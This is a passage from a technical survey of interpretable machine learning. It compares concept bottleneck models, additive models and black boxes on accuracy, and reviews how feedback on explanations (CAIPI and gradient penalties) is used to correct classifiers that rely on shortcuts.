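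Some features of the construction limit its force. Sufficiency is only approximate, with a gap of about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01, and the gap closes only as p goes to zero, when nothing remains to correct. The harm becomes arbitrarily large because b does, but b also increases the spread of the profits. Relative to the variance of the profit, the harm always stays below 4p, or 4% here. A residual that recorded property, Z = U, would avoid the problem, and Espinosa Zarlenga's training term favours such a residual because the fully corrected prediction would then be exact. The theorem shows that checking sufficiency and localisation is not enough to certify a model as safe to correct. It fits Espinosa Zarlenga's own caveat about the head and gives a concrete case of what can go wrong.

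### Two errors that cancel

Correcting every concept is in any case unusual. A model may have hundreds, and a person will check the few that seem relevant. Partial corrections can do harm even without leakage, as the two-concept loan model shows. Its head is

score = 1 + 3 × (steady job) − 3 × (high debt)

Suppose the head has learned from true values and is right for all four combinations, and g outputs only 0 or 1. An applicant submits statements from an account she shares with her partner. The salary and the loan shown are her partner's, but g attributes both to her and predicts 1 for each. The true values are both 0. The score is 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, so she is approved. This is the correct decision, because the true values also give a score of 1.

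| Corrected | Steady job | High debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | Approve, correct |
| Job only | 0 | 1 | −2 | Refuse, wrong |
| Debt only | 1 | 0 | 4 | Approve, correct |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | Approve, correct |

A clerk who notices that the salary isn't the applicant's and corrects only "steady job" turns a correct approval into a wrong refusal. If she then corrects the debt, the approval returns. If she had corrected the debt first, the decision would have stayed correct throughout. Verghese and colleagues describe more generally how correcting one concept without the others that go with it can produce a combination the head doesn't handle well, even when the concept set is complete. In this example the head handles every combination properly, but the decision is still wrong because the half-corrected record doesn't match the real applicant.

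The example also limits what one can infer from a failed correction. Parisini and colleagues treat poor performance under intervention as a sure sign of leakage. That makes sense for their own score, which they compute after correcting all concepts. But after a partial correction, performance can be poor without leakage if two errors had cancelled each other out and only one was corrected.

Verghese and colleagues give a condition that would rule out all such harm on average: correcting one more concept must never increase the average error, whichever concepts have already been corrected. Checking every case is infeasible for a large model, because 50 concepts have about 10¹⁵ subsets, but training can penalise violations on a sample of them.

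### What the proofs leave open

In the two-concept model, correcting "steady job" first changes a decision only if g has predicted high debt. It then reverses a correct approval if g wrongly predicted both a job and debt, and it fixes a wrong decision if the debt is real or if g missed a job that exists. The correction is harmful on average only if the first kind of case outnumbers the second, which has to be determined by counting. Shared accounts might be common at one bank and rare at another, and a proof can't establish how common they are. It also can't establish which concept a clerk will check first, whether she will stop after one, or whether she will enter the right value.

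The same holds for the results on explanations. Only tests on trained networks can show how often attributions mislead, and how much accuracy a model loses by doing without them depends on the task. Rudin's claim that an accurate white-box model usually exists is also about the datasets people use in practice. If she is right about a given task, the bank needs neither a bottleneck nor an attribution for it.

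## Accuracy comparisons on tables, images and text

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes two camps in the field. One expects accuracy to fall as models become easier to explain, and therefore prefers black boxes, while the other rarely sees such a loss in practice.

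### Rudin's argument

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) finds no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability across the whole process of turning data into knowledge. People who can read a model notice faults in the data, repair them and train again, so readability can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from free-text trouble tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, performance differed by at most 1% between algorithms. The significant gains came from reading the models and reprocessing the data, and the most accurate final predictors were sparse models. But this is a participant's account of one project, and it doesn't show what a team with a black box and a good explainer would have achieved.

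Her other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. The short list is also less exposed to typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error is 73% on a form with 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and 2% on a form with two. Benchmarks with clean inputs don't measure this advantage. The two models may also be equally accurate because the records contain little that any model could use, so COMPAS is weak evidence about tasks where more is predictable.

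Rudin and her colleagues concede that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be sparse, particularly if it has to be extremely small. They reconcile this with their claim by distinguishing interpretability from sparsity. They define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints that make it easier to understand in its domain, and those constraints differ between domains. A model with fifty curves may therefore count as interpretable, although a clerk would find the term to correct much more easily in a model with four.

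### The Rashomon set

Why should a simple model be as good as a complex one? The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call the collection of these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For a class of models F and a small tolerance ε,

Rashomon set = {f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + ε}

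Rudin and colleagues cite work by Semenova and others showing that a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain an interpretable model. As a simplified example, suppose one in every 1,000 candidate models is simple enough to read, and good models are as likely to be simple as bad ones. The probability that a Rashomon set of 100 independently drawn models contains at least one readable model is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. With 5,000 models, it is above 99%.

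The argument assumes that good models are as likely to be simple as other models are. This is plausible for a table of salary, debts and years in a job, where each column helps predict repayment, but not for a photograph, where no single pixel helps much in telling whether the picture shows a crow. A short formula over pixels will therefore be a poor model, even if many complicated networks tie for the best accuracy. Rudin accordingly limits her claim about simple classifiers to structured data with meaningful features. For images, sound and free text, she and her colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage, but argue that a network can be designed to be interpretable without losing accuracy.

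Even on tables, finding a good simple model can be computationally hard when one exists, as Rudin and colleagues acknowledge. Models in a Rashomon set may also disagree about individuals. The four scorecards in the previous section fitted past borrowers equally well but split two against two on the new applicant. A bank that replaces its network with an equally accurate scorecard may therefore refuse different people.

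### Additive models on tables

The strongest white-box model for tables is the explainable boosting machine, a generalised additive model that learns its curves from many small decision trees. It is usually compared with black-box boosted trees such as XGBoost, which add up hundreds of trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones and able to combine several inputs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the two methods as comparable in accuracy. On census data for predicting income, the explainable boosting machine's developers reported an AUC of 0.928, against 0.927 for XGBoost. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

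One well-known dataset isn't enough to establish which type of model is more accurate, and the result depends on what the additive model is allowed to include. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) compared several white-box models on six datasets, four of which appear below. For bike rentals and house prices, the measure is root-mean-square error, where lower is better.

| Model | Bike rentals (error) | House prices (error) | Census income (AUC) | Diabetes (AUC) |
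|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 141.9 | 0.728 | 0.907 | 0.825 |
| Boosting machine, one curve per input | 99.8 | 0.550 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| BAM, 15 simple components | 66.0 | 0.589 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
| Boosting machine, curves and pairs | 49.4 | 0.462 | 0.929 | 0.831 |

For diabetes, a plain linear model is almost as accurate as any other model. For bike rentals, fitting a curve to each input reduces the linear model's error by 30%, and adding functions of two inputs at a time halves the remaining error. Koike attributes the difference to strong interactions between the inputs. Suppose that people rent 400 bikes at eight in the morning and 200 at noon on working days, but 100 at eight and 300 at noon on weekends. Both hours average 250 rentals, so the curve for the hour is flat. The best additive model predicts 300 at both hours on working days and 200 at both hours on weekends, an error of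 100 each time. A function of both hour and day can predict all four numbers correctly.

These pairwise functions make the model harder to read. At the default setting in Koike's test, the boosting machine may add five pairs per input, so the 13 inputs of the bike data can produce up to 65 surfaces on top of the 13 curves. Koike objects that such surfaces are often so irregular that nobody can check them against what is known about the subject. His own model, BAM, allows only 15 components, each a single smooth hill or valley over at most two inputs. These limits make it less accurate, and its error on bike rentals is a third higher than that of the full boosting machine. The comparison supports Rudin's concession about sparsity more than her general claim, because the most accurate white-box model on bike rentals is also the one with the most to read.

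### Trees, rules and foundation models on tables

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tables. On the 137 tables with a numerical outcome, the explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best. Decision trees did much worse, and linear models were near the bottom. On the 79 tables with a yes-or-no outcome, the boosting machine led only slightly, and the results of most other methods overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. Dataset properties such as size and class balance didn't reliably predict which method would do best.

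A likely reason is that a yes-or-no decision hides many errors. Loan scores of 1 and 4 lead to the same approval, so two models can disagree about the score and make identical decisions. When a model predicts the size of a loss, any error in the number reduces its accuracy. Rudin's examples, rearrest and grid failure, are mostly yes-or-no predictions. However, Billa and colleagues compared white-box models only with one another, so the models' overlapping scores don't show how far any of them falls short of a black box. They also limited trees to a depth of six to keep them readable. The methods designed to produce especially compact models took considerably longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax".

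Short rule sets can also be extracted from a black-box model. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) selects between 5 and 30 rules from a boosted ensemble and compares them with tree-based models of the same size learned directly from the data. The extracted rules were consistently more accurate on the four datasets the paper shows in detail. The ensemble helps find the rules, but people use only the rules, which they can read and edit, so the method avoids Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations.

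*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. If power means improvement over guessing, and a complex model raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, then a simple model with 90% of that power reaches 86%. A bank may accept a four-point loss in exchange for a readable model, but if it handles a million applications a year, that loss means 40,000 more wrong decisions.

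Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that neural networks generally have no advantage on tables, but the case for these networks has grown stronger since then. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on many tables. It uses the rows of a new table as examples to predict the missing outcomes, without further training. Hollmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that one such model, TabPFN, beat tuned boosted trees on tables with up to 10,000 rows. It scored 0.95 against 0.82 for the strongest tuned rival, on a scale where the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Such a scale can turn half a percentage point into a large difference, so it doesn't show how many more borrowers the network would judge correctly.

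The same technique can produce readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a network that estimates all the curves of an additive model in a single pass. Users can edit the curves, but the network that produces them remains opaque. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models are competitive with networks particularly when data are scarce, while trees are likely to perform worse than networks when datasets are huge and the features are poorly defined.

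### Concept bottlenecks on x-rays, birds and animals

Rudin and colleagues list the original concept bottleneck models among the designs that gain interpretability without losing accuracy. The results in Koh and colleagues' 2020 paper support this for one of its two tasks. On knee x-rays, the jointly trained concept model had a root-mean-square error of 0.42 grades, slightly lower than the 0.44 of an ordinary network. On bird photographs, the ordinary network identified the species correctly 82.5% of the time, the joint model 80.1%, and the independent model, the version best suited to correction, 76.0%.

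*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with newer designs and three sets of photographs. The black box is a network trained only on the class labels. Among the newer designs, AR-CBM predicts the concepts one after another so that each can depend on the earlier ones, while IntCEM represents each concept by vectors and is trained with practice corrections. The paper also adds its own penalty for storing unneeded details of the image in the concept values.

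| Model | Birds | Animals | Varied objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 91.9% | 89.3% | 86.6% |
| Joint concept bottleneck model, graded values | 70.8% | 87.6% | 79.7% |
| Best newer design, no penalty | 76.1% | 88.4% | 87.3% |
| Best design with the penalty | 77.8% | 88.6% | 87.9% |

The best concept-based models match the black box's accuracy or come within a point of it on animals and varied objects, but they remain 14 points behind on birds. Bird species can differ in details that a fixed list of attributes doesn't include, whereas a short description is usually enough to tell a zebra from a whale.

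The bird figures also show how unstable such comparisons are. Koh and colleagues measured a gap of 2.4 points between the joint model and an ordinary network, while Galliamov and colleagues measured 21.1 points on the same dataset. The black box in the second study was nine points more accurate than the one from 2020, and the concept model was nine points less accurate. Differences in networks and training can evidently affect the gap more than the bottleneck itself does.

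### Concept models on a shared backbone

Many recent designs avoid part of this problem by starting from a trained network, the backbone, and leaving it unchanged. The usual choice is CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model adds a concept layer to such a backbone. In a label-free version, a language model lists concepts for each class, and software automatically scores each image for each concept, for instance by how closely the image matches the words "striped fur". The natural black-box comparison is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the backbone's output, because both models then start from the same output.

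*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a concept-based model with a linear probe on seven datasets. The model scores the image and each class name on the same concepts. For each class, it multiplies the two scores for each concept and adds the five largest products, then predicts the class with the highest total. A person can list the five concepts that produced a total. The model was on average 3.9 points less accurate than the linear probe. The gap was 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), 2.0 points on ImageNet (1,000 classes) and 9.5 points on birds.

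Shi and colleagues also tested the model without any training on the target dataset, using a general vocabulary of 15,000 concepts. The average loss compared with CLIP used the same way rose to 9.8 points, and accuracy on birds fell from 62.3% to 36.3%. They suspect that the general vocabulary lacks the attributes that distinguish species.

Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, varied how many concepts a prediction may use. Their method gives each concept a cone in a curved space. Broad concepts such as "animal" have wide cones that contain the cones of narrower concepts. An image activates a concept to the extent that it lies inside that concept's cone. The table gives the method's accuracy at different limits on the number of concepts, along with the accuracy of a linear probe on the same backbone.

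| Dataset | 5 concepts | 20 concepts | 100 concepts | Best at any number | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 44.3% | 60.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 76.3% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 49.3% | 65.7% | 71.3% | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet | 17.9% | 44.2% | 56.8% | 58.1% | 65.4% |

The model's best result on ImageNet is 7.3 points below the linear probe, and with five concepts the loss is 47.5 points. The accuracy lost by adding a concept layer therefore depends heavily on how much of the layer a person is expected to read. A person can manage to find the wrong concept among five, but with so few concepts this model is of little use on ImageNet.

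### Text classifiers

Concept-based text classifiers work similarly. In CB-LLM (Sun et al., 2025), a language model generates concepts for each class, such as "dull plot" for a negative film review. A sentence-embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, scores how well each training text matches each concept. The classifier learns to reproduce these scores and passes them to a linear head.

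Sun and colleagues compared the concept-based model with RoBERTa, an ordinary language model fine-tuned for the same tasks, on four datasets: two of reviews, one of news stories and one of encyclopaedia entries. The concept-based model came within about one percentage point of RoBERTa on all four. But this result includes a correction to the automatic concept scores. For each training text, the correction sets the score of every concept that belongs to a different class to zero. Without it, the model trailed by roughly four to five points on three of the datasets. Because the correction uses the class label, the corrected scores give the network more information about the answer than the text's similarity to the concepts would.

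All four tasks are also easy, since the ordinary model gets about 95% or more right. Sorting news into sport and business mostly requires recognising a few topics, which concepts can represent well. The results are weaker evidence about tasks such as judging whether an argument is sound or a contract clause is enforceable.

### What makes comparisons unfair

A concept model on a strong backbone can beat a black box on a weak one. In Uyterlinde and colleagues' tests, an older label-free model reached 73.8% on ImageNet with a version of CLIP trained on 400 million image–text pairs. The linear probe on the same backbone reached 78.5%, so the concept layer lowered accuracy by almost five points. The linear probe on a backbone trained on only 20 million pairs reached 65.4%, and comparing the concept model with that probe would make concepts appear to improve accuracy by eight points. Even a comparison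 on one frozen backbone leaves out the stronger black box that training the whole network for the task might produce.

Large concept sets cause a less obvious problem, because a linear head may be able to undo the concept layer. Suppose the backbone outputs two numbers, a and b, and the black box computes the class score 3a + b. A concept layer with arbitrary weights produces

"fur" = a + b

"wings" = a − b

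If "fur" is a + b and "wings" is a − b, a head that computes 2 × "fur" + 1 × "wings" gets 3a + b, exactly the black-box score, even if neither value has anything to do with fur or wings. Larger models can match the black-box score in the same way whenever the layer has at least as many independent concepts as the backbone has outputs. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even random concept layers can be accurate. High accuracy with thousands of concepts is therefore no evidence that the concepts match their names.

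Limiting the number of concepts makes this much harder. In Shi and colleagues' comparison at five concepts, the LM4CV method fell to 3.8% on ImageNet, while their own model reached 70.5% on the same backbone. But results under such limits are not comparable between papers either. With five concepts on ImageNet, Shi and colleagues report 52.9% for LF-CBM, a standard label-free model, while Uyterlinde and colleagues report 17.4% for a model also called LF-CBM, nominally under the same limit. The backbones and training differ, and the way concepts are counted may differ too. For instance, each class in Shi and colleagues' own model can use a different set of five concepts, so a prediction among 1,000 classes may draw on far more than five in all.

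Leakage can also raise accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues trained models on birds with graded concept values and with values forced to yes or no. Under joint training, the graded version was more accurate, at 70.8% against 65.0%. Under independent training, it was no more accurate (63.9% against 64.4%). This pattern would be expected if the gain came from information that leaked into the graded values during joint training. IntCEM, among the most accurate designs without the penalty, also had the worst score on a measure of impurity within concepts, 8.7 against 4.7 for the joint model.

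However, leakage and accuracy don't always rise together. Galliamov and colleagues' penalty reduced the joint model's impurity from 4.7 to 2.0 while raising its accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7%. They had chosen the penalty's settings using the same model and dataset, so the improvement may be overstated, but similar improvements appeared in other designs.

### The price of concept labels

A black box needs one label per training image, while an ordinary concept bottleneck model also needs a label for every concept. The bird dataset has 5,994 training photographs, so labelling 112 attributes in each adds about 670,000 labels to the species names. A fair comparison would put the same labelling effort into the black box's training data, for example by adding more photographs. Benchmarks usually hold the number of images fixed and ignore the work of labelling concepts.

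Koh and colleagues reduced the noise in the bird labels by taking a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of a species showed black wings, they recorded black wings for every bird of that species, even where a branch hid them. This requires only 22,400 values, one for each of 112 concepts in each of 200 species. Because all birds of a species then have identical concept labels, those labels provide far more information about the species than an annotator's description of a single photograph would. However, two bank borrowers with the same job and debts may differ in whether they repay, and a majority vote cannot remove that difference without falsifying the records.

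Automatic labelling takes little human effort but can introduce a similar shortcut. Shi and colleagues use a language model to list concepts for each class and an object detector to look for them in the training images. The detector searches each image only for concepts on the correct class's list, and in the main experiments all other concepts are labelled absent. If a cat is lying on a sofa but "sofa" isn't on the list for cats, the sofa is labelled absent. The concept layer then learns partly to recognise sofas and partly to recognise which class's list applies. This can help the model predict the class while making its prediction about the sofa wrong, and a person checking the model would rely on that sofa prediction.

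The next table lists the measured gaps. A positive gap means the black box was better, and accuracy gaps are in percentage points.

| Data and task | Readable or concept-based model | Black box | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, census income | Explainable boosting machine, AUC 0.928 | XGBoost, 0.927 | None | Developers of the machine |
| Table, New York grid failures | Simple and complex algorithms on fixed data | Same comparison | At most 1% between any two | Rudin |
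| Images, knee x-rays | Joint concept model, error 0.42 | Ordinary network, 0.44 | Slightly negative | Koh and colleagues |
| Images, birds | Joint concept model, 80.1% | Ordinary network, 82.5% | 2.4 | Koh and colleagues |
| Images, birds | Best concept model, 77.8% | Network trained on labels only, 91.9% | 14.1 | Galliamov and colleagues |
| Images, animals | Best concept model, 88.6% | Network trained on labels only, 89.3% | 0.7 | Galliamov and colleagues |
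| Images, birds | Five concepts per class, 75.0% | Linear probe, same backbone, 84.5% | 9.5 | Shi and colleagues |
| Images, ImageNet | Five concepts per class, 81.9% | Linear probe, same backbone, 83.9% | 2.0 | Shi and colleagues |
| Images, ImageNet | Any number of concepts, 58.1% | Linear probe, same backbone, 65.4% | 7.3 | Uyterlinde and colleagues |
| Images, ImageNet | Limit of five concepts, 17.9% | Linear probe, same backbone, 65.4% | 47.5 | Uyterlinde and colleagues |
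| Text, reviews, news and encyclopaedia entries | CB-LLM with label-based correction | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | About 1 or less | Sun and colleagues |

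## Simulated experiments: feedback on rules and input attributions

A designer may prefer a black-box network where it is clearly more accurate, as on bird photographs, if people can still correct it. Designers can apply people's corrections by retraining the network, either on altered cases or with a penalty. Researchers have tested both methods mainly with simulated users.

### The CAIPI loop

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, built CAIPI on top of active learning, a procedure in which software picks the cases whose labels should help the model most. Each round has six steps:

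1. The software selects an unlabelled case, typically one about which the model is unsure.
2. The model predicts its label.
3. LIME explains the prediction with a linear model in which at most k inputs may have a nonzero weight.
4. The user responds. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the right label and nothing else. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the inputs that LIME shows as relevant and that she considers irrelevant.
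5. For each marked input, the software makes c copies of the case with the same label and a random or otherwise changed value for that input.
6. The software adds the case and its copies to the training data and retrains the model.

The loop stops when the model is good enough or the question budget runs out. CAIPI lets the user mark wrongly used inputs only when the prediction is right. If the bank's network wrongly refuses a reliable borrower because of her postcode, the clerk supplies only a label. The clerk can mark the postcode when the network correctly refuses someone else for the same bad reason.

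The copies weaken the shortcut but don't remove it, because the original records stay in the training data and the postcode still helps predict default. Suppose 90 of 100 past borrowers inside the high-default district defaulted, and 10 of 100 outside it. The default rates differ by 80 percentage points. If a clerk marks the postcode for all 200 borrowers and the software makes one copy of each with a random district, the difference falls to 40 points. With c copies it is 80 / (1 + c), or about 13 points for c = 5. If she marks only 20 borrowers, half of them defaulters, five copies of each reduce the difference only to about 53 points.

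The choice of replacement value also matters. Teso and Kersting allow the software to take it from another training case with the same label. This would not work in the loan example, because 90% of defaulters live in the district, so a defaulter's copy would usually get a postcode from the district too.

Early explanations can be arbitrarily bad because the model has hardly learned anything. Teso and Kersting (2018) point out in their preprint *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* that such explanations may draw the user's attention to irrelevant parts of the case, and suggest showing explanations only after some initial rounds.

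### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, correct the network through its training loss, without extra cases. A person supplies a mask A, where A_nd is 1 if input d is irrelevant for case n and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

loss = Σₙ −log p(correct label of n) + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d A_nd × (∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here p_nk is the probability the network gives to class k for case n, and the θᵢ are its weights. The first term penalises wrong answers, and the last is a standard penalty on large weights. The middle term penalises the network if a small change in a marked input would change the log probabilities. Cases without a mask contribute nothing to this term.

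Suppose a borrower repaid, and her salary and postcode both have the favourable value 1. The clerk has marked the postcode as irrelevant. Two candidate networks each compute a score z and a repayment probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). With two classes, the gradient in the middle term is (1 − 2p) × the postcode's weight. The table uses λ₁ = 0.01 and leaves out the last term.

| Network | p | Classification loss | Gradient at the postcode | Squared | Total loss |
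|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = salary + 3 × postcode | 0.982 | 0.018 | −2.89 | 8.36 | 0.102 |
| z = 3 × salary | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 |

The network that uses the postcode assigns a higher probability to the right answer, so it would have the lower loss without the penalty. The penalty raises its loss above the other network's, so training favors the other network.

Ross and colleagues found that penalising the gradient of the log probability worked best, and the example suggests why. The gradient of the plain probability is p(1 − p) × 3 = 0.053, whose square is only 0.003, so at the same λ₁ the postcode network would still have the lower loss. A network could reduce this penalty by becoming more certain. The log version has a smaller weakness, because its gradient is zero when p is exactly 0.5, however large the postcode's weight.

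The strength of the penalty, λ₁, is difficult to choose. Designers usually try several settings and keep the one that is most accurate on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this favours networks that use it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the answer and reason terms are about equally large. If λ₁ is much too high, the network learns little from the labels and does no better than guessing.

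### Decoys in the corner

Most tests use pictures with an artificial shortcut. In the decoy version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, every image has a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Ross and colleagues' network scored 96% on ordinary test digits. When trained on images with the squares, it classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When masks marked the squares during training, its accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

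They also joined two unrelated tables, one on iris flowers and one on breast cancer, so that either half could predict the label. The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower columns from the test cases. After they trained the network with those columns marked, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

In a test with tiny coloured images, two rules fitted the training labels equally well: the four corners have the same colour, or the three pixels at the top middle all have different colours. Without masks, networks always learned the corner rule. Masks on about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made them switch to the other rule, and 50 masks were enough if every training batch included masked images. With masks that ruled out everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images instead of almost 10,000.

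Teso and Kersting used a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Without corrections, their network classified 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised this to 82%, three copies to 85% and five to 86%. The gradient penalty also reached 85%. They added all the copies in advance, so this test had no loop of questions and answers.

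Simulated experiments tested the correction loop on coloured images and on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. On the images, corrections had little effect on a standard linear classifier, which spreads its weight over many inputs. A variant designed to use few inputs moved clearly towards whichever rule the simulated user endorsed. A correction can therefore fail because nothing in the chosen type of model pushes it to drop the marked inputs. On the newsgroup posts, corrections steadily improved the explanations, but the "user" was a feature-selection algorithm that had selected about a fifth of the words as relevant.

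A person may also be unable to say in advance which inputs are irrelevant. For such cases, Ross and colleagues train one network, mask the inputs it was most sensitive to, train another, and repeat. An expert can then choose among networks that are accurate for different reasons. On the decoy digits, the second network recovered normal accuracy without any human mask, although later networks sometimes relied on the squares again.

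### Six methods on the same data

In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared CAIPI's copies with the gradient penalty (RRR) and four related methods. RRR-G penalises marked regions in a GradCAM map, a coarse heat map taken from inside an image network. RBR uses influence functions, which estimate how training cases affect a prediction. CDEP isolates the marked region's contribution to the prediction and penalises it. With HINT, people instead mark the valid region, and training rewards the network for relying on it.

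Friedrich and colleagues used decoy digits and clothing, as well as photographs of skin lesions, some of which have coloured patches next to the lesion. The columns on the right show the change in accuracy on clothing, in percentage points, when the simulated user gave only half the mask or put it in the wrong place.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions | Half the mask | Misplaced mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
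| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | – | – |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| Heat-map penalty (RRR-G) | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| Influence penalty (RBR) | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| Decomposition penalty (CDEP) | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| Reward for the valid region (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | +21.0 | −3.2 |
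| Altered copies (CAIPI) | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | +3.4 | −1.2 |

No method was best on every measure. RBR was best on digits, but misplaced masks reduced its accuracy on clothing to 21%. Misplaced masks hardly affected CAIPI's copies, but the copies lost most of their benefit when the mask covered half of the decoy, because every copy still contained the other half. CAIPI also needed the most masks, whereas the gradient penalty needed only a few dozen to overcome the decoys in the digits.

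CDEP's results are suspicious because two thirds of its gain on clothing, and nearly all of its gain on digits, appeared even when the masks marked an irrelevant part of the image. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that it fails a basic sanity check, since the effect of a correction should depend on what the user marks. They consider incomplete masks nearly as good as complete ones for all methods. Their figures support this for the gradient penalty but not for CAIPI, which gained 29.4 points on clothing with complete masks and 3.4 with half masks. HINT gained 21 points with half the mask and nothing with the whole one, which suggests unstable training.

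In a further test, Friedrich and colleagues trained networks on the decoys for 50 rounds before starting the corrections. All methods except CDEP and RBR brought accuracy back up. A bank could therefore try to repair a network it already uses, although it would have to train the network further.

No method improved accuracy on skin lesions. The test set excluded photographs with the coloured patches but still contained other possible shortcuts. After one network had learned to ignore the patches, its heat maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which the researchers had not known to be a problem. This discovery is useful to someone checking the heat maps, and it also shows that penalising a network for relying on one bad reason can leave it relying on another.

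### A repaired network that still looks broken

Besides accuracy, Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the decoy area an explanation highlights. On clothing, the gradient penalty reduced this share from 25% to 0% when measured with input gradients, the explainer that the penalty itself uses. The share fell only from 35% to 24% when measured with GradCAM, and from 58% to 27% with LIME.

Yet this network classified 89.4% of the test images correctly, about the same as a network trained without decoys (89.1%). If it still relied heavily on the squares, their random shades in the test images should have lowered its accuracy. LIME was therefore probably highlighting squares that the network had largely stopped using. A user who saw only LIME's explanations would keep marking the squares and conclude that her feedback had no effect.

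In one example of the opposite error, GradCAM highlighted nothing near the square, although the uncorrected network depended on it. A user would have approved that explanation, so CAIPI would not have prompted a correction. Friedrich and colleagues assume in their comparison that the explainers are correct and list this as an open problem.

Correcting a network that has little wrong with it may also lower its accuracy. In *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) trained networks on clothing images with decoys, using masks that marked either what to ignore or what to focus on. Their uncorrected network already scored 87.7%, far above the 48% and 58% in the other studies and close to the accuracy that Friedrich and colleagues measured without decoys. It had evidently learned to rely mostly on the clothing. Masks of what to ignore lowered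 accuracy to 85.5%, and masks of what to focus on lowered it to 85.2%.

The explanations still improved. Hagos and colleagues scored the overlap between the heat maps and the clothing from 0 to 1, and the score rose from 0.27 to 0.44 with masks of what to focus on, and to 0.65 with masks of what to ignore. They consider this worth the small loss of accuracy. But the training penalised the same kind of heat map that they scored, so part of the improvement may be limited to the heat maps.

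### What a mask tells the network

A mask helps most when the data cannot distinguish a good reason for a prediction from a bad one. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) study what happens without a mask, when penalties are applied to the weights of a linear layer whose inputs include known concepts, valid but unnamed features, and shortcuts.

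Suppose owning property should add 4 to an applicant's score, and in the bank's records property owners are exactly the people who live outside the high-default district. Any two weights for property and district that add up to 4 fit the records equally well. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights is 4 for every such pair in which neither weight is negative, so training may produce a weight of 0 for property and 4 for district, the shortcut. A penalty on the squared weights is 16 for that solution and 8 for an even split, so it favours the split, which halves the shortcut's weight but also gives property only half the weight it should have. Hong and colleagues prove that the squared penalty reduces reliance on shortcuts at the risk of suppressing valid features, while the absolute penalty may even increase that reliance.

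If a clerk marks the district as the shortcut, a penalty on that weight alone produces weights of 4 for property and 0 for the district. She has supplied information that was missing from the data, but she has to know which of the two is the shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that many methods for removing shortcuts also require someone to detect the shortcut beforehand.

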